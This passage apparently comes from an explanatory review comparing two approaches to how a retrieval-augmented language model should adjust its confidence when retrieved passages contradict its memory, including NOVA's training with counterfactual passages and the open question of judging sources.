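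Soudani and colleagues are therefore right about collections that the operator controls, and about facts that changed after the model's training. A model that still names a former president as the current one should lose confidence when a current source contradicts it, because answering from memory would repeat the error. Liu and colleagues' rule suits sources that strangers can edit, as long as the model already has reliable knowledge of the subject. On obscure subjects, the model's confidence without documents should be low anyway, so a filter will withhold the answer under either rule.

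In practice, the two rules conflict less than they appear to. Soudani and colleagues exclude contexts that contradict themselves, while NOVA's training examples for this rule always combine a gold passage with at least one counterfactual passage. NOVA also does not simply restore the earlier confidence. In the example about the alien's home planet, the trained model identified that the three passages named three different planets and stated a confidence of 10%, compared with 80% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues say the rule is meant to avoid overconfidence when evidence is unreliable, which is close to the second axiom's requirement.

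The two approaches conflict when a single passage contradicts the model and nothing else in the context contradicts that passage. The model cannot distinguish a gold passage that corrects a false belief from a counterfactual passage that contradicts a true one. The system can choose the right approach only if it has information about the source, such as who could have edited the document and when.
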